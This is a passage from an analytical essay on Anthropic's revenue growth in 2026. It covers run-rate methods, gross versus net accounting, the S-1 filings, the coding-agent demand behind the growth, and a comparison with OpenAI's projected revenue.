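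OpenAI reports some of its revenue gross and some net. It pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue and reports the total before this payment, which is closer to Anthropic's approach. For sales through Azure, however, it records only the 20% that it receives. Patience (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* that a dollar of cloud sales counts as a dollar for Anthropic and about 20 cents for OpenAI.

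That comparison is accurate, but it reflects both an accounting choice and a difference in the underlying deals. OpenAI records 20 cents per dollar because that is its share of the sale. Anthropic seems to keep much more of each sale, so net booking would reduce its reported revenue by far less than 80 cents per dollar. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that the switch would reduce its total revenue by about 6–10%. If about half of the revenue comes through marketplaces, the cloud providers keep roughly 12–20% of each marketplace sale.

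OpenAI has suggested a much larger correction. In an internal memo leaked in April 2026, its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, accused Anthropic of using accounting methods to make its "revenue look bigger than it is," according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). *OpenAI revenue chief accuses rival Anthropic of goosing revenue projections* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Dresser put the overstatement at about $8 billion. Gizmodo pointed out that this would lower Anthropic's run-rate revenue from $30 billion to $22 billion, below OpenAI's roughly $24 billion.

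The $8 billion figure looks too high. It is 27% of $30 billion, so if about half of Anthropic's sales already went through marketplaces in April, the cloud providers would have had to keep more than half the price of each of those sales. A correction of 6–10% would put Anthropic's pace at $27–28 billion, still ahead of OpenAI's. Neither estimate comes from published accounts, and OpenAI stood to benefit from the larger one.

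By September, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI under either method. Its run-rate revenue was about $65 billion and OpenAI's was about $40 billion, and Axios calculated that Anthropic would still lead by $19–21 billion with net booking.

Anthropic had no immediate comment on the memo, so its main defense is its claim to be the principal. Dresser also said that OpenAI's own numbers were closer to the standard for a public company. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said in Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* that neither company was reporting on a basis that "would survive a Big Four audit." That was too harsh on gross booking, at least. An S-1 has to include audited annual accounts, and Anthropic still books marketplace sales gross in its S-1, according to *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

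### What a doubling in two months measures

The run rate can exaggerate what Anthropic has earned and still measure its growth fairly well. If the company uses the same formula each time, the multiplier cancels out in a comparison between two run rates. Dividing by 13 gives about $690 million of sales in 28 days for the $9 billion run rate at the end of 2025, and about $1.46 billion for the $19 billion run rate in early March. Customers were therefore spending roughly twice as much in four weeks as they had two months earlier.

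The effects of gross booking and policy violators on the growth factor cancel out in the same way, as long as their shares of revenue stay constant. Even fairly large changes in these shares would have had little effect. If marketplaces keep 20% of each sale and their share of Anthropic's sales had jumped from 30% to 50% in those two months, net run-rate revenue would still have roughly doubled, from about $8.5 billion to $17.1 billion. If policy violators' share had risen from 5% to 7%, excluding them would lower the growth factor only from 2.11 to 2.07.

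A temporary burst of spending is a more serious alternative explanation. To produce the whole increase, it would have had to add about $770 million in sales over 28 days, and the run rate should have fallen once those days left the window. Instead, Anthropic announced run rates of more than $30 billion on April 6 and $47 billion in May. The 28-day windows behind the early March and April figures do not overlap, so the same burst could not have raised both. Lee did not have the later figures in mid-March, but the $14 billion run rate announced on February 12 was already some evidence of a steady climb.

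How fast revenue grew is less certain than whether it grew. An increase from $9 billion to $19 billion in two months is growth of about 45% a month. If the two figures were two and a half months apart, the rate would be 35%. You and Bye warn that the dates and amounts in such reports are too uncertain to take these calculations literally.

Some sceptics even suspected that Anthropic had invented the revenue. Willison and the technology analyst Evans (2026) replied that this would be securities fraud, and that the IPO filings would soon reveal the real numbers. This is a good argument against fabrication, but it does not rule out a flattering choice of calculation method.

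A doubling of the run rate shows that customers' spending roughly doubled, but not that the spending was profitable. It also doesn't show whether businesses are trying Claude for a month or have come to depend on it, since both kinds of customer add the same amount to the run rate if they spend the same.

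## What customers were buying and whether it would last

Most of the new spending seems to have gone to software development. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* attributes Anthropic's growth mainly to business demand for Claude's coding abilities. The company's main coding product is Claude Code, an agent that can do tasks such as fixing a bug by reading and editing the project's files, running tests and trying again if they fail. Claude Code came out as a research preview in February 2025, almost a year before the surge, so its release alone can't explain the timing.

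Willison (2026) argues in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that coding agents became good enough for everyday work with two models released in November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In January 2026, Anthropic released Cowork, an agent for office work that reads files and operates other software, as Rijo (2026) describes in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on February 5.

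The dates fit this explanation fairly well. Anthropic's run-rate revenue grew by an average of about 20% a month in 2025 and by roughly 35–45% a month in early 2026. But Claude Code's own sales accounted for at most about 30% of the increase between the end of December and mid-February. Its annualized revenue rose from $1 billion in late 2025 to $2.5 billion in February, according to Patience, while the whole company's rose by $5 billion. Coding as a whole probably accounted for much more of the increase, because rival coding tools such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot also pay for access to Claude.

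A change in pricing may have added to the surge. Anthropic's Enterprise plan used to include enough usage for a typical workday. According to Willison, the company replaced this with a monthly fee of $20 per seat plus the full API price of all usage. An Anthropic spokesperson said the change was made in November 2025, and existing customers moved to the new terms as they renewed their contracts. Willison, who pays $100 a month for an individual plan, used about $1,200 worth of Claude Code at API prices in 30 days. Under the new terms, an employer would owe about $1,220 for the same usage.

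Some of the growth could therefore have come from customers paying more for the same amount of work, which can happen only once. The accounts suggest this was not the main cause. 极客公园's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* puts usage-based revenue at $3.8 billion in 2025, or 83% of the total, and $13.1 billion in the first half of 2026, or 80%. A large shift from subscriptions to usage fees should have raised the usage-based share, unless subscriptions elsewhere were growing even faster.

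### Why an agent costs more than a chatbot

Anthropic charges API customers by the token, a piece of text that averages somewhat less than a word. Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million input tokens, which the model reads, and $25 per million output tokens, which it writes. An agent uses far more of both than a chatbot because it calls the model again after every step. Each call normally includes everything from the earlier steps, so the model reads the same material many times.

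Suppose a chatbot user sends 1,000 tokens and gets 500 back, while a programmer gives an agent a bug that takes 40 steps to fix. The agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code, each step adds 2,000 more, and the model writes 500 per step. Anthropic offers caching, which stores material the model has already read. Storing it costs a quarter more than the normal input price, and rereading it costs a tenth of that price.

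| | Chat question | Agent task, no caching | Agent task, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 1,000 | 2,360,000 | 2,360,000 |
| Output tokens | 500 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Input cost | $0.005 | $11.80 | $1.74 |
| Output cost | $0.0125 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Total | about 2 cents | $12.30 | $2.24 |

Even with caching, fixing the bug costs about 130 times as much as answering the question. The cost also grows faster than the length of the task, because later steps reread a longer history. An 80-step task would cost about $6, 2.7 times as much as the 40-step one. A company's bill can therefore climb steeply without any new users if its programmers give the agent longer jobs.

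According to Anthropic's S-1, Enterprise users who did not use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average in the third quarter of 2026, while the top 5% of Claude Code users spent about 20 times as much. The second figure covers only the heaviest users, so the typical Claude Code user presumably spends much less than $1,500 a month. 极客公园 nonetheless summarizes this as the gap between ordinary users and Claude Code users.

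### Who was paying

In February 2026, about 500 businesses were spending more than $1 million a year on Claude, and by early April more than 1,000 were. According to the S-1, more than 1,900 customers each generated at least $1 million in the twelve months to September 30, including about 250 that generated at least $10 million, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*.

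These counts use different definitions. Patience describes the February and April figures as annualized spending, so a business could qualify after one month of about $83,000. The September count requires customers to have spent $1 million over a year. A customer whose spending grows by 20% a month reaches that total only when its annualized spending is about $2.3 million. The rise from 1,000 to 1,900 therefore understates how much the group grew. *Weekly Top Picks #118* (Alberto, 2026) refers to "$1M+ annual contracts." Such contracts would be firmer evidence than either count, but a customer that pays by usage can spend $1 million without having committed to it.

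Much of Anthropic's revenue came from its largest customers. Sacra's *Anthropic* reports that 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each over the twelve months, for a total of $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue. About 10,000 of them spent less than $1 million each, so that group can't have supplied more than $10 billion. The remaining 1,900 must have supplied at least $16 billion, or about 45% of all revenue.

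Anthropic has become less dependent on its largest customers. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) reports that two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of revenue in 2025, or about $550 million. Investors guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue, and the top five together accounted for about 25%.

The top five customers' share of revenue was also falling during the year. Sacra puts it at 21% in the third quarter, which implies about 29% in the first half if they were the same five companies. All other customers paid about $13.4 billion in the third quarter, more than the roughly $11.5 billion they paid in the first half. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, does not consider customer concentration a major issue. That seems right about the risk of losing any one customer, but it is less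 reassuring if the big customers are similar businesses that might all cut back for the same reason.

### How much came from Meta

Meta is the best-known example of a single customer that may have distorted the figures. A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked colleagues by how many tokens they used. Together they used 60 trillion tokens in the last 30 days of records. Alberto estimated that this cost about $540 million a month after a 40% discount, or $6.5 billion a year. That would explain more than half of the rise in Anthropic's run rate from $19 billion in early March to $30 billion in early April.

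The estimate is probably several times too high. It implies an average price of $15 per million tokens before the discount, which is right only if the models wrote half of the tokens. In the agent task above, they wrote less than 1%. With that mix and the same discount, 60 trillion tokens would cost about $190 million a month without caching or $34 million with it. That is between $0.4 billion and $2.2 billion a year.

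This correction assumes that the leaderboard counted tokens again each time a model reread them. It very likely did, since the top user's total was 281 billion, or more than 100,000 tokens a second around the clock. Alberto also warned that Meta probably had ways to lower its bill, and concluded that Meta was one factor among several.

The S-1 supports the lower range. A customer paying $540 million a month would have passed 10% of Anthropic's nine-month revenue in a little over six months, and no customer did. Meta has since stopped encouraging employees to use as many tokens as possible, and Anthropic's run rate kept rising. The leaderboard is also weak evidence about the increase from $9 billion to $19 billion that Lee wrote about, because most of that increase happened before those 30 days.

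### How easily customers could leave

About 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 was usage-based, and Franzen reports that much of Anthropic's revenue comes without a long-term commitment. According to Sacra, Anthropic had $13.8 billion in contracted revenue that it had not yet recognized at the end of September. That is about two months of sales at the $81 billion annual pace Anthropic reported for October 31.

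Customers without long-term contracts may still be happy with Claude. The research firm Forrester, in *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, advised businesses to resist such contracts to avoid being locked in to one supplier. A company that followed this advice could keep buying Claude for years, but it could also switch quickly if a rival released a better model.

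Customers change models often. Lorica (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO* that more than 80% of third-quarter revenue came from models Anthropic had released in the six months before September. This is partly good for Anthropic, because customers upgraded to its newer models instead of leaving. But it also means that older models soon bring in only a small share of revenue, so Anthropic has to keep winning the same customers again with new models.

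Some of Anthropic's big customers also compete with it. Cursor sells its own coding agent alongside access to several companies' models, and it built its Composer 2.5 model on a Chinese open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. Sacra, citing Forbes, says that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market. Such moves would hurt Anthropic without reducing overall demand for AI.

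The best evidence that customers stay is net revenue retention, which compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier, counting those who have left as spending nothing. Excluding individuals on its Pro and Max plans, Anthropic's was about 900%, meaning that the group spent about nine times as much as it had a year earlier.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier. If the 900% applied to all of it, customers who were already buying Claude a year earlier would account for roughly three-quarters of sales. So the surge seems to have come mostly from existing customers buying more, though Lorica points out that many of them had started out spending very little. The measure also doesn't show what they will do after their first full year of heavy spending.

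### Companies set limits

By spring 2026, some of those customers were alarmed by their bills. Uber's chief technology officer said the company had used up its full-year AI budget within a few months, mostly because of Claude Code. *The State of AI, 2026* (Alberto, 2026) reports that Uber then capped monthly spending at $1,500, that Amazon told employees not to use AI tools without a clear purpose, and that JPMorgan circulated a memo about excessive spending. Microsoft canceled its internal Claude Code licenses.

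Alberto calls much of the spending "honeymoon revenue." Many companies were trying coding agents seriously for the first time, and some engineers were running agents in loops just to climb internal leaderboards. Employers can cut that use without losing anything, so it should not count as lasting demand.

Willison thinks the stories about budgets show closer to the opposite. Uber set its 2026 budget in 2025, before the tools had become much better, so the budget was unsurprisingly too small. Willison also thinks a good price makes customers wince before they agree to pay it. This fits Uber, which limited its spending but did not end it. It fits Microsoft less well, although Microsoft also wanted employees to use its own coding agent. Salesforce, in contrast, raised its AI budget tenfold (Evans, 2026).

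Uber's cap also looks less severe compared with the figures in the S-1. If it applies to each employee, as seems likely, it is about what the top 5% of Claude Code users on Enterprise plans spend. A limit at that level would prevent the largest bills and let most programmers use the tools much as before.

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* reports that revenue still rose 47% between the second and third quarters, a sharp slowdown from 144% the quarter before (Nolan, 2026). This growth suggests that such limits were not both common and strict. Some companies were clearly cutting back, but others increased their spending by much more than those companies saved. The limits may still have contributed to the slowdown, though Mowshowitz puts more weight on rivals' models having caught up with Claude.

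### Whether the buyers gained

Demand is more likely to last if customers get more out of AI than they pay for it. The best-known test of this was discouraging. METR published the trial in July 2025, and Lee and Thompson cited it that November. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. Before the trial they expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

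The trial is a poor guide to the tools that companies were buying in 2026. The programmers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which predate the improvement that Willison describes. They also knew their projects unusually well, which left less for an AI tool to help with. The trial's more durable finding is that programmers can be badly wrong about whether AI is saving them time, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that their employers are benefiting.

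METR began a second experiment in August 2025 and described the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026). Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with a plausible range from 15% less to 9% more.

METR did not trust these numbers, because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do by hand. AI presumably helps a lot with those tasks, so the experiment probably understated the savings. METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it could not say by how much.

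A fairly small gain in output would justify the expense. If a programmer costs an employer $200,000 a year, or about $16,700 a month, even $1,500 a month of AI pays for itself once the programmer produces 9% more work of the same value. METR's two estimates of the working time saved, 18% and 4%, would allow about 22% and 4% more work, so they fall on either side of the break-even point for the heaviest users. Someone who spends $200 a month would need to produce only about 1% more.

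More code does not necessarily mean more value, however. Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said that Claude Code was behind 25% of the company's code commits (saved changes to its software) in one quarter, but that it was "very hard to draw a line" from such statistics to more useful features for customers. Uber may have gained from using the tool, but his comments show that a large, technically skilled buyer couldn't demonstrate a gain.

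A more encouraging example comes from the accounting firm PwC, which cut an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days, according to Sacra. But PwC also sells projects built around Claude, so it had good reason to publicize a success.

Economy-wide statistics are unlikely to settle the matter soon, because spending on Claude is still small relative to the economy. If customers gained twice what they pay Anthropic at its October pace, the total would be about $160 billion a year, or roughly half a percent of US GDP. Ordinary fluctuations in productivity could easily hide a gain of that size, and some of it would go to customers outside the United States.

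The evidence makes it plausible that many employers of programmers gain from coding agents at current prices. The evidence is much weaker for other kinds of office work. The continued spending is some further evidence that customers benefit, since finance departments had seen the bills by spring and most kept paying. But companies can spend for a year or two on something they only hope will pay off.

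### Would coding revenue fade?

Kedrosky's argument could hold even if customers are satisfied. Thompson summarizes it as the possibility that revenue from coding agents is a "sugar high," with explosive growth now and much slower growth once adoption among software engineers peaks. The number of programmers is limited. A company's spending jumps when it first gives them agents, and it can't repeat that jump once they all have one.

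After that, revenue depends on how much each programmer spends. If there are 30 million professional programmers in the world, a round number within the range of common estimates, they would spend $72 billion a year at $200 a month each, less than Anthropic's October pace for all its products. At $1,000 a month, they would spend $360 billion. So Kedrosky could be right that user growth will soon slow but wrong about revenue, if programmers keep giving agents longer and harder work.

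Falling prices make this revenue harder to sustain. Rijo quotes Anthropic's statement in its S-1 that Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. A customer that switches from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would have to run about 67% more tasks to spend as much as before. Lorica thinks coding has room to grow this way, because companies may build more software when it becomes cheaper. But an insurer that processes claims faster does not get more claims to process.

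Kedrosky's argument would matter less if other office work took over as the source of growth. Anthropic says that Cowork's early adoption outpaced Claude Code's at the same stage. This is a favorable sign, but faster adoption was easier to achieve because Anthropic had many more customers when it released Cowork in January 2026 than when it released Claude Code in February 2025. The claim is also about adoption, not revenue.

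The spending figures are less encouraging. Enterprise users without Claude Code spend less than $75 a month each, so it takes at least 20 of them to match the spending of one of the heaviest Claude Code users. The consulting firm Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, according to Sacra. If each spent $75 a month, Deloitte would pay about $420 million a year, or about half a percent of Anthropic's October revenue pace. To earn substantial revenue from office workers, Anthropic would need many customers of that size, or the workers would have to start giving Claude the kind of long tasks that make programmers' usage expensive.

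Coding agents may also spread beyond programming. Willison argues that they can automate anything a person can do by typing commands into a computer, so they can serve many other professions. Some Claude Code revenue may already come from tasks such as data analysis. In September 2026 Anthropic began merging Cowork with its ordinary chat application, which should make it easier for people who only ask questions to try delegating work.

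By the end of September, the fade that Kedrosky warned about had not clearly begun. Revenue was still rising by almost half in a quarter, ten months after the release of the models that set off the surge. Growth had slowed a great deal, as Kedrosky would expect, but programmers moving some of their work to a rival's agent would also have slowed it. Spending by non-programmers had not yet grown enough to show that Anthropic could keep up its pace without programmers.

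## What Anthropic's filed accounts showed

Anthropic reported $33.2 billion of revenue for the first nine months of 2026, more than twice its forecast from the previous fall for the whole year. It published its accounts for the first time in October 2026. Until then, people debating its sales had to rely on company announcements and leaks.

### What the filings added

Anthropic sent the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a confidential draft of its S-1 on June 1 and made a version public on October 26. According to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026), the public version included accounts up to June 30, with revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Anthropic left the share price, the number of shares and its total computing commitments blank. An amendment on November 2 added the third quarter,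 and a second on November 10 gave the run rate for October 31.

The revenue figure for 2025 should be the most reliable, because only the annual accounts in an S-1 need an audit. The accounts for 2026 are unaudited, and the run rate is based on unverified internal data, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus.

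The filings mostly confirmed what had leaked. Wheatley (2026), in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, traces the first-quarter figure in the press to the Wall Street Journal and the third-quarter figure to a Financial Times report on a private meeting with investors. The second-quarter projection comes from The Next Web.

| Quarter of 2026 | Leaked or projected revenue | Filed revenue |
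|---|---|---|
| First | $4.8 billion | $4.73 billion |
| Second | $10.9 billion (projection) | $11.56 billion |
| Third | $16.8 billion | $16.96 billion |

Rijo reports $16,286 million for the first half and $11,555 million for the second quarter, so the filed figure for the first quarter is the difference, $4,731 million.

Leaks about private companies are not always this accurate. In October the Financial Times cut its figure for OpenAI's annualized revenue from about $68 billion to $50 billion because of a miscalculation. Even the correct leaks about Anthropic left out important details, such as whether the $16.8 billion was gross or net of the cloud providers' share. The S-1 reports revenue gross, and its figure is so close to the leaked figure that the latter was almost certainly gross too.

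### The forecasts against the results

Anthropic's 2025 revenue was nearly $4.6 billion, about 12 times the previous year's, according to a Reuters report on the draft prospectus, relayed in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). That was about 2% below the forecast of $4.7 billion.

This forecast was easy to get nearly right because most of 2025 was over when it leaked. Anthropic had taken in $1.16 billion in the first half and $1.38 billion in the third quarter, so it needed about $2.16 billion in the fourth quarter to reach the forecast $4.7 billion. It took in about $2.05 billion, or 5% less. The 2025 accounts gave sceptics no reason to expect the revenue surge of early 2026.

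| Quarter | Revenue | Growth from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | $1.38 billion | |
| Fourth, 2025 | about $2.05 billion | about 48% |
| First, 2026 | $4.73 billion | about 130% |
| Second, 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% |
| Third, 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% |

Anthropic had forecast revenue of $15.2 billion for all of 2026. It passed that amount before the end of June, probably in the last ten days of the month, judging by its rate of sales at the time. It passed January's higher forecast of $18 billion by about the middle of July. Its best-case target for the end of 2026 was a run rate of $26 billion, and on April 6 it announced a run rate of more than $30 billion.

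By the end of October, Anthropic had probably also taken in more than the $38.9 billion it had forecast for all of 2027. A run rate of $81 billion means sales of about $6.9 billion in October, which would bring the ten-month total to roughly $40 billion. If that pace held through November and December, revenue for 2026 would be about $54 billion. Lee made the same kind of calculation in March, when the flat-pace estimate for the year was about $18 billion.

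Critics could still object to how Anthropic counts its revenue, since it books marketplace sales gross and includes sales to customers who broke its usage policies. The highest estimates of these two effects, 10% and 7%, would together reduce nine-month revenue from $33.2 billion to about $27.8 billion, still 83% above the full-year forecast. OpenAI's accusation in April implied a cut of about 27%, which would leave around $24 billion.

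Growth on this scale also can't have come from a handful of new accounts. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from just over 950 to more than 11,900 in twelve months. This roughly 12.5-fold increase almost matches the 12.3-fold rise in third-quarter revenue.

The sceptics who doubted that Anthropic could triple its revenue in 2026 were wrong by a wide margin, and Anthropic's own forecast was also too low. If revenue for the year reaches $54 billion, it will be about three and a half times what the company forecast in the fall of 2025, a figure that sounded ambitious at the time. This is not much of a reason to trust the company's later forecasts, which could be far too high.

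### Checking the announced run rates

The accounts also provide a test of the run rates that Lee and Thompson relied on in March. If Anthropic had exaggerated those rates, its first-quarter revenue should have been lower than the announcements implied.

A simple way to estimate that revenue is to assume that the pace rose in a straight line between published figures: $9 billion at the end of December, $14 billion on February 12, $19 billion in early March (taken as March 3) and $30 billion on April 6. The revenue for each period is then its average pace multiplied by its length in years.

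| Stretch | Days | Average annualized pace | Implied revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1 to February 12 | 43 | $11.5 billion | $1.35 billion |
| February 13 to March 3 | 19 | $16.5 billion | $0.86 billion |
| March 4 to March 31 | 28 | $23.5 billion | $1.81 billion |
| First quarter | 90 | | $4.02 billion |

Anthropic reported $4.73 billion, which is about 18% more.

The most likely reason for the gap is the 28-day window. A run rate based on the last four weeks uses average sales over that period, and when sales are climbing steadily, that average is about the level they had reached two weeks before the window ended. Anthropic's run rate was growing by about 46% a month, so its sales would have risen by almost a fifth in those two weeks. Moving every published figure back by 14 days and repeating the calculation gives about $4.8 billion, within 2% of the reported amount.

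The match is less precise than it looks, because several of the published figures were rounded or given as "more than" some amount, and it's unclear exactly when each 28-day window ended. But an error large enough to matter for Lee's argument would have shown up. If the true pace had been 25% lower than announced throughout, first-quarter revenue would have been around $3.6 billion, even after the correction for the window.

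The third-quarter figures are also consistent with each other. The run rate reportedly rose from $65 billion at the end of July to about $71 billion at the end of September, an average of $68 billion. Ehsan annualizes the quarter's reported revenue and gets $67.8 billion.

This is good evidence that the revenue was real and that the run rates described it fairly. In March, the run rates somewhat understated the company's sales because of the window used to calculate them. The test doesn't help settle the dispute over gross booking, since Anthropic uses that method for both the run rate and the accounts, and any exaggeration would appear in both.

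### How growth changed after March

Anthropic's run rate kept climbing after Lee's article. Fortune (2026) gives $47 billion for May, and The Next Web reports that the company passed $50 billion on June 1, the day it submitted its draft S-1. Reuters (2026), citing an unnamed source, reports that the run rate had topped $65 billion by the end of July. Ehsan calculated $71 billion for September 30, and Anthropic published a figure of $81 billion for October 31 in the second amendment.

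| Period | Run rate at start and end | Average growth per month | Average added per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of December to April 6 | $9 billion to $30 billion | 46% | $7 billion |
| April 6 to June 1 | $30 billion to $50 billion | 32% | $11 billion |
| June 1 to end of July | $50 billion to $65 billion | 14% | $8 billion |
| End of July to end of September | $65 billion to $71 billion | 5% | $3 billion |
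| October | $71 billion to $81 billion | 14% | $10 billion |

Growth averaged 33% a month over the seven months to the end of July and about 8% a month over the next three. The slowdown began well before August, since the monthly rate in the table had already fallen by more than half between the spring and early summer.

October looks like a recovery in dollars but not in percentage growth. Anthropic added $10 billion, close to the most it had ever added in a month, but its growth rate of 14% was far below the spring's. The dollar figure is probably the better guide to whether customers are still increasing their spending. The growth rate is more useful for judging whether growth can continue at anything like the pace of early 2026, and it suggests that it can't.

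Growth was weakest in August and September, at an unrounded 4.5% a month, but even that compounds to about 70% a year, which is fast by ordinary standards. If October's rate lasted for a year, revenue would rise almost fivefold.

### Why it slowed

Quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, mostly because revenue was starting from a much higher level. Revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and by $5.4 billion in the third. Another increase of $6.8 billion would have meant growth of only 59%.

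This leaves a shortfall of $1.4 billion, which price cuts partly explain. Anthropic says in the filing that contractual discounts and lower prices on new model versions reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is about two-fifths of the shortfall, if there were no similar cuts in the quarter before.

Nolan suggests that competitors may have forced the cuts by lowering their own prices. This would fit Mowshowitz's view that rivals' models had caught up with Claude. If so, the $600 million understates the effect of competition, because it leaves out the work that customers moved to other companies' models. But it also leaves out the extra use that cheaper models normally attract.

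Spending limits at companies such as Uber may explain some of the rest. The timing roughly fits, since the stories about alarming AI bills appeared in the spring and growth fell in the summer. But no published figures separate customers who capped their spending from customers who left for a rival, and the two would look the same in Anthropic's accounts.

A shortage of computing power may also explain part of the slowdown, if Anthropic had to turn work away. In the third quarter it rented $5.0 billion of computing capacity on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year deals. Anthropic would have had little reason to do this if it was running out of customers, so the rentals are some evidence that demand was higher than it had planned for. The evidence is indirect, however, because AI companies also need computing power to train new models, and the $5.0 billion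 may include capacity for training.

### The October rebound

October's jump is harder to explain than the slowdown. Ehsan calls it impressive but thinks it may not last.

Labor Day may have slightly exaggerated the acceleration in October. Most American offices close that day, which fell within the 28 days that ended on September 30. The 28-day periods that ended on July 31 and October 31 contained no such holiday. Losing one of 20 working days could have reduced usage fees, which make up about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, by at most 5%. If the holiday did reduce them by 5%, September's run rate would have been about $74 billion without it, instead of $71 billion, and growth would have been 7% a month in August and September and 9% in October. The true effect was probably smaller, since many of Anthropic's customers are outside the United States.

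So the holiday can't explain the whole rebound. New models, extra computing capacity or customers returning from rivals could each have contributed, but there is no good evidence yet about which did. One month is also too short to tell a recovery from a temporary burst, so confirming a recovery would take figures from November or December.

Anthropic warns in the filing that its run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply, but most of the slowing had happened before it published the warning.

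Quarterly growth will probably fall again in the fourth quarter, whatever happens to demand. If the run rate stayed at $81 billion through November and December, revenue for the quarter would be about $20.4 billion, 20% more than in the third. If it kept growing by 14% a month, revenue would be about $23.4 billion, or 38% more. Both growth rates are below the third quarter's 47%, because sales grew so little in August and September that the fourth quarter began from a fairly low level. The run rate at the end of December will therefore be a better test than the quarter's revenue of whether the October rebound lasted.

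## OpenAI's projection and demand across the industry

Anthropic's accounts can't show whether customers were spending more on AI overall or just switching to Claude. OpenAI's results are the best check on this, because OpenAI accounted for most of the revenue growth that the two companies had forecast for 2026.

### How OpenAI planned to reach $30 billion

OpenAI expected $20 billion from ChatGPT in 2026, which left about $10 billion of its projected revenue for its API and newer products. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* describes older documents that contain the most detailed public breakdown. In them, OpenAI projected revenue of $100 billion for 2029, with just over half from ChatGPT and about 20% each from the API and other products, such as video generation and AI research assistants.

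Most people who pay for ChatGPT pay a fixed monthly price, so revenue depends on how many people subscribe and which plan they choose. At $20 a month, OpenAI would need about 83 million subscribers to bring in $20 billion a year. A subscriber who starts asking ten times as many questions costs OpenAI more but pays the same.

Corporate customers accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in late 2025 (Smith, 2025, *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028*). Because they paid by usage, they could multiply their spending within weeks when coding agents improved that winter. OpenAI had less of this kind of business, so it could lag behind Anthropic even if its customers were just as enthusiastic.

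### Whether 2026 revenue reached $30 billion

OpenAI is private, so its figures come from leaks and from what executives tell investors and reporters. The $13 billion for 2025 was itself a forecast, but it looks about right. Ghaffary (2026), in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*, cites finance chief Sarah Friar as saying that annualized revenue topped $20 billion in 2025, up from roughly $6 billion the year before. If annualized revenue grew steadily between those two figures, passing $13 billion in August, revenue for the year would be about $12 billion.

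OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $25 billion by February 2026, according to *Demand and revenue gap*, an online compilation of industry figures. If that pace had held, OpenAI would have fallen about $5 billion short of its $30 billion projection for 2026.

OpenAI was slow to achieve the growth it needed, and until the summer the sceptics looked right about it. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, up 18%, which implies about $5.7 billion in the first quarter. If revenue had stayed at the second-quarter level for the rest of the year, the annual total would have been $25.8 billion.

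Revenue then rose almost 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the rebound to demand for newer models and business products. OpenAI ended September with a pace of roughly $50 billion a year. The pace was about the same at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. The estimate below assumes that it stayed the same through December.

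| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7 billion | $6.7 billion ÷ 1.18 |
| Second | $6.7 billion | Reported |
| Third | $10.0 billion | Reported |
| Fourth | $12.5 billion | $50 billion pace ÷ 4 |
| Full year | $34.9 billion | |

OpenAI needed $7.6 billion in revenue after September to reach the projected $30 billion. An annual pace of $50 billion is about $4.2 billion a month, so OpenAI probably reached that total in late November. It would miss the projection only if fourth-quarter revenue fell more than 24% below the third quarter's.

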